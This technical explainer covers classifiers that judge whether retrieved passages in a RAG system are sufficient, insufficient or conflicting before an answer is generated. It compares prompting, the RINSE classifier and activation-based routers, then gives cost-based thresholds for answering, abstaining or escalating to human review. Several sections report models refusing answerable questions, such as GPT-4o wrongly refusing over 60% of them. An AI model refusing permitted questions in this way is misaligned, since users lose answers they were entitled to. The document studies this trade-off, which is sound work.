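# Fast guardrails before generation: classifying retrieved evidence, routing doubtful cases and logging them for human review

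## What a check before generation does, and why it is needed

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions by giving a language model each question together with passages fetched from a collection of documents. A model's own knowledge comes from its training data, which does not include a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe RAG as the default way to give a model such knowledge.

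Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into short passages and builds an index over them. When a question arrives, the system may reword it into a better search query. A retriever then searches the index and returns the best-matching passages, often five or ten, which the system may reorder or trim. Finally, a language model, called the generator, writes the answer from the question and the passages.

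Nothing in that sequence signals that the documents lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this kind of search with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A search by similarity of meaning never reports a miss, and it returns its top five passages even if nothing in the index answers the question.

An evidence classifier supplies the missing signal. It is a small, fast model that takes the question and the retrieved passages as input before generation starts, and labels the passages with an evidence state. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states by the number of answers the passages support. The evidence is sufficient if they support exactly one answer, insufficient if they support none, and conflicting if they support more than one.

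A routing rule, which is a set of thresholds and conditions, then turns the verdict into one of four actions. The system can answer, retrieve again with a new query or a wider search, escalate the case to a human reviewer before any answer goes out, or abstain and tell the user that its documents do not settle the question. The same verdict can lead to different actions. For example, insufficient evidence may trigger a second search the first time and a human review the next. The classifier can make two kinds of error: a false pass, which lets through a case whose evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and a false hold, which stops a case whose evidence was good enough.

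### Why relevance is not enough

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant, "Is there a fee for cancelling my policy, and how much is it?" The retriever might return sufficient evidence, such as a passage with the line "Cancelling before the end date costs £40." It might instead return passages on how to cancel, with the phone number, online form and refund time, but nothing about a fee. Or it might return extracts from two versions of the policy, one with a £40 fee and the other with a £60 fee, and nothing to show which version this customer holds.

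All of these passages are relevant. The ones on how to cancel may even match the question better than the line about the £40, since they are only about cancelling. But they don't answer the question, and they could lead to the wrong conclusion that there is no fee because none is mentioned. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives a similar example, where the question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means a missing page, perhaps because of a mistyped address, is on topic but doesn't help answer that question.

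Word overlap between a question and a passage is a good guide to the passage's topic but a very poor one to whether it contains the answer. Chen and colleagues measured this difference on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. They scored each passage by the share of the question's words that appeared in it. This score ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time. It ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one that a person had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

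*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of sufficient context, the property that matters here. A question Q and a context C, the set of facts in the retrieved passages, have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that would be plausible for Q given C. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right sort of thing, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace. Nobody needs to know A′ in advance, so the definition can be used on live questions.

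It also allows the answer to be false. If the insurer raised its fee last month and the index still holds the old page, the line about £40 is still sufficient evidence for a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because a running system has no correct answer to compare against. A verdict of "sufficient" therefore means only that the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

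Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages, a central point in *SURE-RAG* (2026). One passage might list the fee for each type of policy and another might show which type the customer has, so both are needed to answer the question. Another passage can also resolve an ambiguity or a conflict. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further line about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. Similarly, for the customer with two policy versions, a passage showing which version covers contracts signed in a given year would resolve the conflict.

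Without such a passage, Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient. Huq and colleagues put it in a separate category because they see answering from contradictory documents as a different failure from answering with no support. Their separation is more useful for routing. A second search may well find a fee that the first one missed, but it is less likely to help when both fees have already been retrieved and the question is which one applies.

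### How it differs from a content filter and from a check on the answer

A filter for harmful requests, by contrast, checks for content that the operator does not want the system to handle, such as a request for help with fraud. The cancellation question would pass this filter whatever the retriever had found. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates refusals over flawed information from refusals on policy grounds. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores safety refusals separately, because counting them as careful withholding would inflate the score of any model that refuses often.

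Other checks run after the answer has been generated. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that splits the answer into single claims and looks for passages that support or refute each claim. *SURE-RAG* likewise compares a candidate answer with the passages. Such checks can catch a generator's misreading of good evidence, which an evidence classifier cannot. Joren and colleagues found that, on a small set of hand-labelled questions, five models gave wrong answers in 3.2 to 25.4% of the cases with sufficient context. However, the system must generate an answer before these checks can reject it. A check before generation avoids that work, so a careful operator has reason to run both.

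*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product, in public preview since June 2026, that already mixes the two. One component reads the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer, checks whether the context is sufficient, and identifies what is missing. In the example given, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the component sends the system back to look for them.

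### Why the generator does not reliably notice the gap

The obvious alternative to a check before generation is to instruct the generator to reply "unanswerable" when the passages do not contain the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, drawn evenly from six datasets.

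| Generator | Answered despite insufficient evidence (%) | Refused despite sufficient evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3 | 13.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 68.0 | 7.7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7 | 12.7 |
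| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3 | 0.3 |

Even the best model answered 40% of the questions it should have declined. The two columns should be read together, because a model can look cautious simply by refusing often. Qwen3-0.6B declined 46.3% of the insufficient cases, more than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, but it also declined 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Huq and colleagues saw both tendencies when they asked models to sort cases into the three evidence states by prompt alone. Smaller models tended to answer everything, while larger ones that followed the instruction tended to refuse even when the answer was there.

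Earlier models also abstained less often when given retrieved context. In 2024 Joren and colleagues compared how often three leading models abstained without retrieval and with it. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They interpreted this as a sign that any context makes a model more confident. That may be true, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look, because they appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where the context was sufficient in 77.4% of cases. If so, much of the fall in abstention is the intended effect of retrieval, which gives models the information they need to answer. Rashtchian and Juan reported in 2025 that wrong answers from Google's Gemma rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison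 also calls for caution, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the context fell short, and those may have been harder to begin with.

Newer evidence, however, suggests that retrieval can make models more likely to acknowledge when they don't know an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models in 40 configurations on 300 questions about additions to the game Minecraft. These additions were documented only after the retriever's collection had closed, so the passages could not contain the answers and the models were unlikely to know them. Averaged across configurations, responses acknowledged not knowing the answer to 17.1% of the questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Even with retrieval, more than two in five responses lacked this acknowledgement. The rate had no significant link to a model's size or release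 date.

Some of the failures look just like the bad inference about the cancellation fee. Qwen3 32B was asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, and its passages listed other kinds of armor. It replied that copper armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points, when the true figure was 4.

Results on business documents are no more reassuring. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, started from 491 real queries in the logs of working RAG systems and tested 13 models, most of them much larger than those in Chen and colleagues' test. When the documents lacked the answer, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7% of cases. When the documents contradicted each other, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, pointed this out in 44.3%. With explicit instructions on handling such cases, all 13 models recognised conflicts better, but only two refused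 significantly more unanswerable questions. One likely reason is that conflicting figures both appear in the text, while nothing in the text marks a missing fee.

Muhamed and colleagues, who planted flaws in passages that had supported a correct answer, report best scores of 73.0% with single documents and 47.4% with several. A refusal counts toward these scores only if the model also names the right kind of flaw. On a separate measure of whether models refuse at all, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for refusal, but it was so cautious that it also wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Its accuracy in naming the flaw was only 54.1%.

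Mohammadi's pilot study, from November 2026, is the best evidence for leaving the job to the generator. Its questions had three parts, and the reference material covered only some of them. With no instruction about the gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. A stronger model acting as judge put the reduced rates at 2% and 9%.

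An instruction probably worked here and failed for Chen and colleagues mainly because the material differed. Model quality can explain only part of the gap, since Llama 3.1 8B is no larger than several of the models that did badly in their test. Mohammadi used short, tidy summaries by a single author, 30 cases in all, while Chen and colleagues used passages from existing datasets and swapped some of them for closely related distractors. One good sentence in the prompt might therefore work well for an insurer with few, clean documents. But the models in Mohammadi's test still made a subtler error: they stated claims more firmly than the source did, so that "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In the same way, "a fee may apply" could reach the customer as "a fee applies".

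Operators can also train the generator itself to abstain, but this can make it decline answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, a model trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it was built from, but tried to answer only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Chen and colleagues object that such training rewards a model for answering from memory, whichever passages it is given, so it teaches the model the limits of its memory rather than how to judge evidence. The operator must also repeat the training for every new generator, whereas a separate classifier can be reused.

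None of these tests used the leading models of late 2026 as generators, and those may do better. A system that relied on the evidence state alone, and always held back when the context was insufficient, would also lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested were right on 35 to 62% of such questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model remembered the rest, or the model had learned the answer in training. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions, however. On the hand-labelled set, whose questions Joren and colleagues chose to depend on the context, the share was between 7.7 and 23.1%. A question about one insurer's cancellation fee is much more like the questions in that set, because a model has little chance of guessing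 the amount. A customer who gets the right figure by luck also has no document to point to.

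## How a classifier judges the retrieved evidence

The retriever's score for its best match is the easiest signal of evidence quality to use, because every RAG system already has it. An operator could hold back every question whose top score falls below a threshold. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) tested this rule on coding assistants' searches for relevant files in a software project. In 345 cases the project contained useful files. In another 50, all real issues, the cause lay outside the project and no file would have helped. A search succeeded if it put a useful file in the top 20 or, where none existed, returned nothing. Thresholds chosen on some projects and applied to others made every retriever worse. Success fell from 49.9% to 29.4% with a word-matching retriever, from 48.9% to 33.4% with one that compares meanings, and from 46.3% to 22.0% with BM25, a standard keyword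 method. The threshold for the meaning-based retriever rejected 94% of the searches with no useful file, but also 62% of those with one. Qin and Xie also paired 32 issues with the wrong project. With these included, the word-matching threshold seemed to help, but it had rejected all 32 of them and only 34% of the real no-answer cases. A retrieval score can therefore identify a question from the wrong field, but it is unreliable for detecting when documents on the right topic lack the answer.

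To find such a gap, a classifier has to compare the passages with what the question asks for. Some do this from the text alone, while others use the numbers the generator computes as it processes the prompt.

### Prompting a language model to judge

The most direct method is to prompt a language model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. In 2024 Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, a question, its passages, instructions based on their definition of sufficient context, and one worked example. They tested it on 115 deliberately hard cases, in which even insufficient contexts often named the person or thing in the question. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of cases, compared with 87% without the worked example. With so few cases, its true accuracy with the example could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%.

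Joren and colleagues also tested a cheaper judge, FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to grade text, which scored 87.8%. Because FLAMe can process only short texts, they split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and counted the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe accepted any chunk. *SURE-RAG* warns that a similar shortcut in checks on finished answers, relying on the single most favourable passage, will approve an answer when that passage looks supportive but another required fact is missing. FLAMe's errors are consistent with this warning. It accepted 93.5% of the sufficient contexts, the same share as Gemini, but 14.7% of the contexts it accepted were insufficient, compared with 6.5% for Gemini.

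A check that runs on every question has to use far less compute than generating an answer, so it needs a much smaller model. Prompting works badly at that size. When Chen and colleagues gave the instructions from Joren and colleagues to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, its labels were barely better than chance. The model did somewhat better when they used a shorter prompt and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, instead of having it write out a label.

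*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) uses a more elaborate pipeline built around a compressed version of Mistral 7B. Before answering, the pipeline computes four scores: how well the best passage matches the question, how many of the question's words appear in the passages, how vague the question is, and how much the passages differ from each other. It then prompts the model to assess whether the context is sufficient, and a fixed list of rules determines whether it answers, asks the user to clarify, or abstains. In a test on 900 cases, the pipeline abstained in only 13.3% of those where it should have.

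At least one of the four scores measures the wrong thing. The pipeline treats passages as conflicting when their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, are far apart. This score would miss a conflict between two versions of an insurance policy that differ only in the cancellation fee, because their embeddings would be almost identical. Passages on two unrelated subjects would score much higher without contradicting each other.

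Baidya concludes that a model has to learn this behaviour in training, and reports that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have, on a larger test set. The fine-tuning result is useful, but the conclusion is too general, because Baidya tried prompting on only one small model and Gemini did well with a prompt alone. The comparison between pipelines is also shaky, because a results table gives plain RAG an abstention rate of 26.0% on these cases, twice that of the elaborate pipeline, while the text puts it at 9%.

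### RINSE, a small classifier that reads only the text

Chen and colleagues designed RINSE to make the same judgement with small models on the operator's own hardware. Its three components, which they call readers, each check for a different way the evidence can fall short.

The content reader checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces and finds the best match for each window among the passages. It measures the match both by shared words, with rare words counting for more, and with a small model trained to rank search results. A small trained formula then turns the pattern of strong and weak matches into one score. For "Is there a fee for cancelling my policy, and how much is it?", passages on how to cancel would match the windows about cancelling but only weakly match those about a fee.

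The span reader, a 125-million-parameter model, checks whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. For each passage, it scores the most likely answer phrase and the option that the passage has no answer. The difference between the two scores is the passage's margin, and the reader keeps the largest margin. A line containing "£40" should score well. To train the reader, Chen and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer sentences with other text on the same topic, so the model had to learn more than topic matching.

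For questions whose answer is spread over several passages, RINSE's latent reader feeds the question and the five best-ranked passages together into the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It takes the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for the last token at its 17th layer and measures how far that vector points in a fixed direction. This direction is the average difference between the vectors for sufficient and insufficient evidence in the training data. The Qwen2.5 model writes no text here and is separate from the generator, which plays no part in the classification.

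RINSE then adds up the three results:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

Here q is the question, E is the set of passages and |E| is the number of passages. The sum runs over the three readers, and hᵣ is the raw score from reader r. The term cᵣ(|E|) corrects for the size of the set. It is the score reader r tends to give a set of that size, estimated from the training data as αᵣ + βᵣ log(1 + |E|). Without this correction, a large set would look better than it is, because the span reader keeps its best result and each extra passage is another chance of a high score. The mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ of the corrected scores in training put the three readers on the same scale.

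For example, the passages on how to cancel might score 1.1 standard deviations below average on content, 0.3 below on answer spans and 0.2 above on the joint reading, for a total of −1.2. A higher total means the evidence is more likely to be sufficient. The readers have equal weights because the best one varies by dataset, and a live system cannot predict which kind of gap a question will have.

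Chen and colleagues had to extend the size correction to larger sets because no training example had more than 22 passages, while one test dataset had sets of up to 120. They padded training examples with 5 to 100 passages from other questions, which changes the size of a set but not its label, and fitted a curve to the results. This extension and a change to the latent reader's training together raised the score on that dataset from 0.673 to 0.773.

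### How to read the accuracy figures

Chen and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier scores the sufficient case above the insufficient one. Both cases in a pair are built from the same source example, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

They built or collected the insufficient cases in several ways. In one example, the question is "When was Parasite's director born?", and one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director while another gives his year of birth. Deleting the passage with the year makes the evidence insufficient. So does replacing it with a passage about an award the film won, or keeping both passages and asking where the director was born.

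RINSE scored 0.837 on average over six datasets. The best of ten earlier methods, a relevance judge from the Self-RAG system, scored 0.746. GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model from OpenAI, scored 0.784 with the instructions from Joren and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained RINSE's span reader once, on a separate dataset. For each test, they refitted the other trainable parts without data from the dataset being tested.

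The table below gives the results by dataset. The last column shows how well a crude rule does on the same pairs, using a clue that is not direct evidence of whether the passages answer the question.

| Dataset | What makes the evidence insufficient | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna | Best crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A different question about the same passage | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 | 0.607 (question wording) |
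| IIRC | Question and passages may both differ | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.891 (number of passages) |
| NeoQA | Missing news articles | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.568 (passage wording) |
| HotpotQA | A needed passage replaced | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 | 0.941 (word overlap) |
| MuSiQue | A needed passage replaced | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.759 (passage wording) |
| Fresh Wikipedia | A different question about the same passage | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 | 0.939 (word overlap) |

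The comparison with GPT-6 Luna favours RINSE. Luna answers only yes or no, so it often gives both cases in a pair the same label (26 to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset). For a yes-or-no judge, pairwise accuracy is the average of the share of sufficient cases it accepts and the share of insufficient cases it rejects. Luna's 0.784 therefore measures its actual decisions, while RINSE's 0.837 measures only how well it orders two versions of the same example. To make decisions, RINSE needs one threshold that works across all questions, and it performs much less well as a gate, as the next section shows.

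### Clues that make a test too easy

The last column of the table matters because a classifier can score well by picking up the same clues. On HotpotQA, a rule based only on word overlap scores 0.941, higher than RINSE. The rule finds the passage that shares the fewest important words with the question and treats a very low share as a sign of insufficient evidence. It works because Chen and colleagues built the pairs by replacing a passage with an unrelated one. The removed passage typically covered 44.8% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while its replacement covered 4.6%. On IIRC, a rule that only counts the passages scores 0.891.

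Chen and colleagues found these clues in their own data and reran the comparison on sets of pairs where one of the clues could not help. On HotpotQA pairs with equal word overlap by this measure, RINSE scored 0.776, down from 0.853. On IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, it fell from 0.926 to 0.773, nearly the same as Luna's 0.774. On NeoQA pairs with equal numbers of supporting articles, it fell from 0.773 to 0.644. On MuSiQue pairs where the answer's text appeared on both sides, its score did not fall and was 0.835. RINSE beat the other small methods in all four checks, so its lead over them looks real. However, its average of 0.837 probably overstates how well it would do on evidence without such clues.

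The same caution applies to its best result, 0.973 on new Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote many of the unanswerable questions in that test by inserting a name that did not appear in the passage, which a check for missing words can catch. Live questions can have similar gaps, for example when a customer asks about a product that the documents never mention, but these are easier to detect than other kinds.

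RINSE's weakest result, 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, is probably the most relevant to an insurer. That dataset's unanswerable questions share many words with the passage, as the cancellation-fee question does. An operator whose documents cover a narrow subject in great detail can expect many such questions. The content reader alone scored 0.579, not far above chance, while the latent reader alone scored 0.712, higher than all three readers scored together. Luna's 0.799 suggests that a larger model still has a clear advantage on these questions.

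The span reader was the weak component on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories. The articles that remain after a deletion still contain plausible names and dates. The span reader scored 0.508, about the same as chance, and lowered the combined score below the 0.799 that the content reader reached alone. NeoQA also gives some support for checking evidence before generation. Because its events never happened, a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Four methods that first generate an answer and then assess it scored between 0.503 and 0.520, since the model was as confident in its unsupported answers as in its supported ones.

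Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE on real search results. They ran two retrievers, BM25 and one that compares meanings, and kept 3,149 questions for which only one retriever returned all the passages marked as necessary. RINSE ranked the complete set higher in 81.3% of cases, averaged over five datasets, against 67.4% for Self-RAG and 80.0% for Luna. Both sets always held five passages, so their size could not reveal which was complete. This test is better evidence for live use than the artificial pairs, but it still compares two sets for each question. A live system must accept or reject a single set.

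Retrieving more passages to be safe can make it harder to tell whether they are enough. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages from other questions to both sides of each pair, RINSE's average score fell from 0.847 to 0.804. (The starting figure differs slightly from 0.837 because they also reordered the passages.) The score dropped only a little on most datasets, but on IIRC it fell from 0.925 to 0.790.

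RINSE's single score also can't show whether passages conflict, and none of the test pairs was designed to contain contradictory passages. For example, the two policy versions with different fees would cover the whole question and contain two good answer phrases, so at least two of the three readers would probably score them highly.

### Reading the generator's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The last token's activation combines information from the question and the passages, and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. Huq and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier, which they call a triage router, could identify the evidence state from this activation.

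The dataset starts from 2,391 questions taken from three existing datasets. Each question has three versions, with five documents per version. In the sufficient version, one document contains the answer and the other four are related distractors. In the insufficient version, none of the five documents contains the answer. The conflicting version has the document with the answer, a copy of it with another name in place of the answer, and three distractors. Because the three versions share a question, a classifier cannot guess the label from the question alone.

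Huq and colleagues also replaced real names with invented ones throughout, to stop models from answering from memory. This seems to have worked. Without any documents, the 16 models they tested scored between 0.24 and 0.36 on the three-way task, where random guessing scores about 0.33.

The router is a logistic regression, a simple classifier. For each of the three evidence states, it multiplies every number in the last token's vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, then converts the three totals into probabilities. Huq and colleagues trained a separate router on each layer, picked the layer that did best on a validation set, and tested it on questions they hadn't used in either step. The best layer was usually near the middle of the model.

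The next table compares the router with the best prompt for some of the models. The false answer rate is how often the router makes a false pass.

| Model | Best prompt, accuracy | Router, accuracy | Router, false answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny (90 million parameters) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
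| Qwen3-Instruct (4 billion) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Granite-3.1-Instruct (8 billion) | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss (20 billion) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-3.1-Instruct (32 billion) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Across all 16 models, the router's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Prompting failed completely for some models. Llama-3.2, for example, did no better than chance when prompted, but the right evidence state could be read from its activations 82% of the time. The model therefore contained information about the gap that did not show in its output.

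Part of the router's lead over prompting is less impressive than it looks, because several of the models that scored near chance when prompted, including Llama-3.2 and Qwen3.5, were base versions. They had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were unlikely to obey a request to refuse. The router's lead was smaller on Qwen3-Instruct, and it vanished on gpt-oss, the only model in the test that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On gpt-oss, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning matched the router's accuracy, though it needed up to 1,024 tokens of output and the router needs none. If this result holds for other reasoning models, the router's main advantage over them would be its efficiency.

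The definition of the false answer rate is ambiguous, but the rate must be a share of only the cases that the system should hold back, which are the insufficient and conflicting ones. With prompts, Qwen3-Instruct mislabelled 34% of the insufficient cases and 24% of the conflicting ones. Each state makes up a third of the test set, so even if every one of these errors were a false pass, they would come to only 19% of all cases, and the reported rate is 28%. The router's rate of 8% for the same model therefore means that it lets through about one in twelve of the cases it should stop.

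False holds are more common. The router wrongly held back 15% of the answerable cases for Qwen3-Instruct, 14% for OLMo-3.1 and 31% for gpt-oss, even though its overall accuracy for gpt-oss was 0.82. The router also gives a probability with each verdict. If an operator acts only on the most confident verdicts, the router makes fewer errors, but fewer questions get answered.

### The value of a separate label for conflict

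To find out whether a third label helps, Huq and colleagues also trained routers that did not treat conflict as a separate state. The three-way routers had a lower false answer rate on all ten models in this comparison. The improvement ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Falcon-H1-Tiny to 6.3 for Llama-3.2. Averaging the ten results gives 9.0% with the separate label and 11.8% without it. (The averages printed in the paper, 10.4% and 12.7%, do not match its own rows but point the same way.)

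A likely reason is that conflicting evidence, like sufficient evidence, contains an answer. A simple classifier that has to group it with documents that contain no answer must find one rule for two very different cases.

It is less clear that the router detects contradictions as such. In every conflicting case, two of the five documents are nearly identical because one is an edited copy of the other. No sufficient or insufficient case includes such a copy by design. A router could therefore learn to spot near-duplicates, much as a classifier on IIRC could learn to count passages. Huq and colleagues showed that simple word statistics cannot solve the task, with an accuracy of 0.356. They also translated the documents of 60 cases into another language and back, and the router still scored 0.83 and 0.80 on two models. But word statistics are poorly suited to noticing that two documents are alike,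 and the copies would remain similar after translation. Real conflicts often come from documents with different authors, layouts and dates, and a router may find those harder.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes another classifier that reads activations, but it detects a different kind of conflict, between a passage and what the model learned in training. If the insurer's fee was £40 when the model was trained and is now £60, that classifier could flag the current policy page as conflicting, although the page is correct and no other document contradicts it. The classifier is therefore unsuitable for finding contradictions between documents.

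### How well the router holds up under change

A router learns from activations, which depend on everything in the prompt. Huq and colleagues trained routers on one prompt and tested them on others. Small changes in wording made little difference. Accuracy dropped when they put the question before the documents instead of after them, and for some of the smaller models it also dropped when they marked up the documents with tags. An operator who edits the generator's prompt should therefore test the router again, even if the edit has nothing to do with evidence.

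The number of documents also matters. Huq and colleagues measured this on two models, using routers trained for each number of documents and routers trained only on five documents.

| Model and training | Accuracy, 5 documents | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Instruct, trained for each number | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, trained on 5 only | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
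| Llama-3.2, trained for each number | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.746 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.2, trained on 5 only | 0.838 | 0.796 | 0.738 | 0.675 |

For Qwen3-Instruct, a router trained on five documents is almost as accurate when tested on 20 as one trained on 20, but its false answer rate is 18.1%, compared with 11.3%. The two routers make about the same number of errors in total, but more of the errors from the router trained on five documents let an unsupported answer through.

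The hardest test used RAGTruth, a collection of more natural RAG examples. Huq and colleagues applied routers for four models to it without further training. Macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65, although accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.92, which sounds better than the results on their own test set.

The F1 score for a label combines the share of cases with that label that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns the label. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores. A high accuracy with a low macro-F1 usually means that one label is far more common than the other, and that the classifier does well on the common label and badly on the rare one. If 92 of 100 cases had sufficient evidence, a router that approved everything would have an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.48, and would miss all eight cases with insufficient evidence.

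The routers did only slightly better than that. With two labels, accuracy and macro-F1 together determine the F1 score for the rarer one, which is between about 0.31 and 0.39. For example, a router would score about 0.33 if it found a third of the rare cases and was right about a third of those it flagged. The rare cases are most likely those with insufficient evidence, which the router is meant to catch. Some of the signal carries over to natural examples, as Huq and colleagues argue from the high accuracy, but too little for an operator to rely on a router trained only on artificial data.

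RAGTruth has no label for conflicting documents, so the test covered only two evidence states and left open whether the router can recognise conflicts in natural documents. The classifier in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also lost accuracy on datasets it had not been trained on. It scored between 96.5% and 98.4% on new examples from its training dataset, and between 79.6% and 88.8% on three other datasets.

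### What each kind of classifier needs

The router needs access to the generator's activations. Operators who run an open model on their own machines have this access, but those who use a model through a company's online service normally receive only text. Each new generator also needs a new router, because the numbers in one model's vectors mean something different in another's, though closely related models can be an exception. Huq and colleagues tested four versions of OLMo-2 and found that a router trained on one fine-tuned version worked well on the other two, but routers did not transfer to or from the base version. Retraining takes fairly little work, because the operator can reuse the labelled examples and only has to run them through the new model and refit the logistic regression.

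RINSE works with any generator, including one accessed through an online service, and an operator can keep using it after changing the generator. But the operator has to run three extra models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and gets no separate verdict for conflicting evidence.

It is unclear whether the router or RINSE is more accurate, because no test has compared them on the same cases and their scores measure different things. The router's 0.91 is the share of cases to which it gave the correct label out of three, and those cases were artificial and all of one design. RINSE's 0.837 is the share of pairs it put in the right order.

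An operator with a closed generator could also combine the two approaches. The evidence state depends on the question and the documents, so the model that supplies the activations need not be the one that writes the answer. A small open model such as Qwen3-Instruct could process each prompt just for the router, as the small Qwen2.5 model does inside RINSE. This would require an extra pass over the passages, but it would add a label for conflict, and changes to the generator or its prompt would not affect the router.

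## Setting thresholds: when to answer and when to hold back

Suppose a classifier estimates an 80% chance that the passages contain an answer. An insurer might accept the 20% risk that they don't for a question about a cancellation fee, while a hospital might not for a question about a drug dose. The two need different thresholds even if they use the same classifier, because a wrong answer about a dose can do more harm than one about a fee.

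### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the evidence is sufficient, F the cost of a false pass, H the cost of a false hold and R the cost of a human review. If correct decisions cost nothing and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer | (1 − p) × F |
| Abstain | p × H |
| Escalate to a reviewer | R |

The system should take the action with the lowest expected cost. Without a reviewer, answering is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p)F < pH, which rearranges to

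p > F / (F + H)

The threshold is 0.5 if a false pass and a false hold are equally harmful, and 0.9 if a false pass is nine times as harmful.

When human review is available, the system can escalate a case instead of answering or abstaining. Let p be the probability that answering is correct, and let F, H and R be the costs of a false pass, a false hold and a review. On average, answering costs less than a review when p is above 1 − R/F, and abstaining costs less than a review when p is below R/H. If a false pass costs the insurer £30, a false hold £5 and a review £3, the system should answer when p is above 0.9, abstain when it is below 0.6, and escalate in between. If a review costs more than FH/(F + H), about £4.29 here, escalating is never the cheapest option and the single threshold of 0.86 applies.

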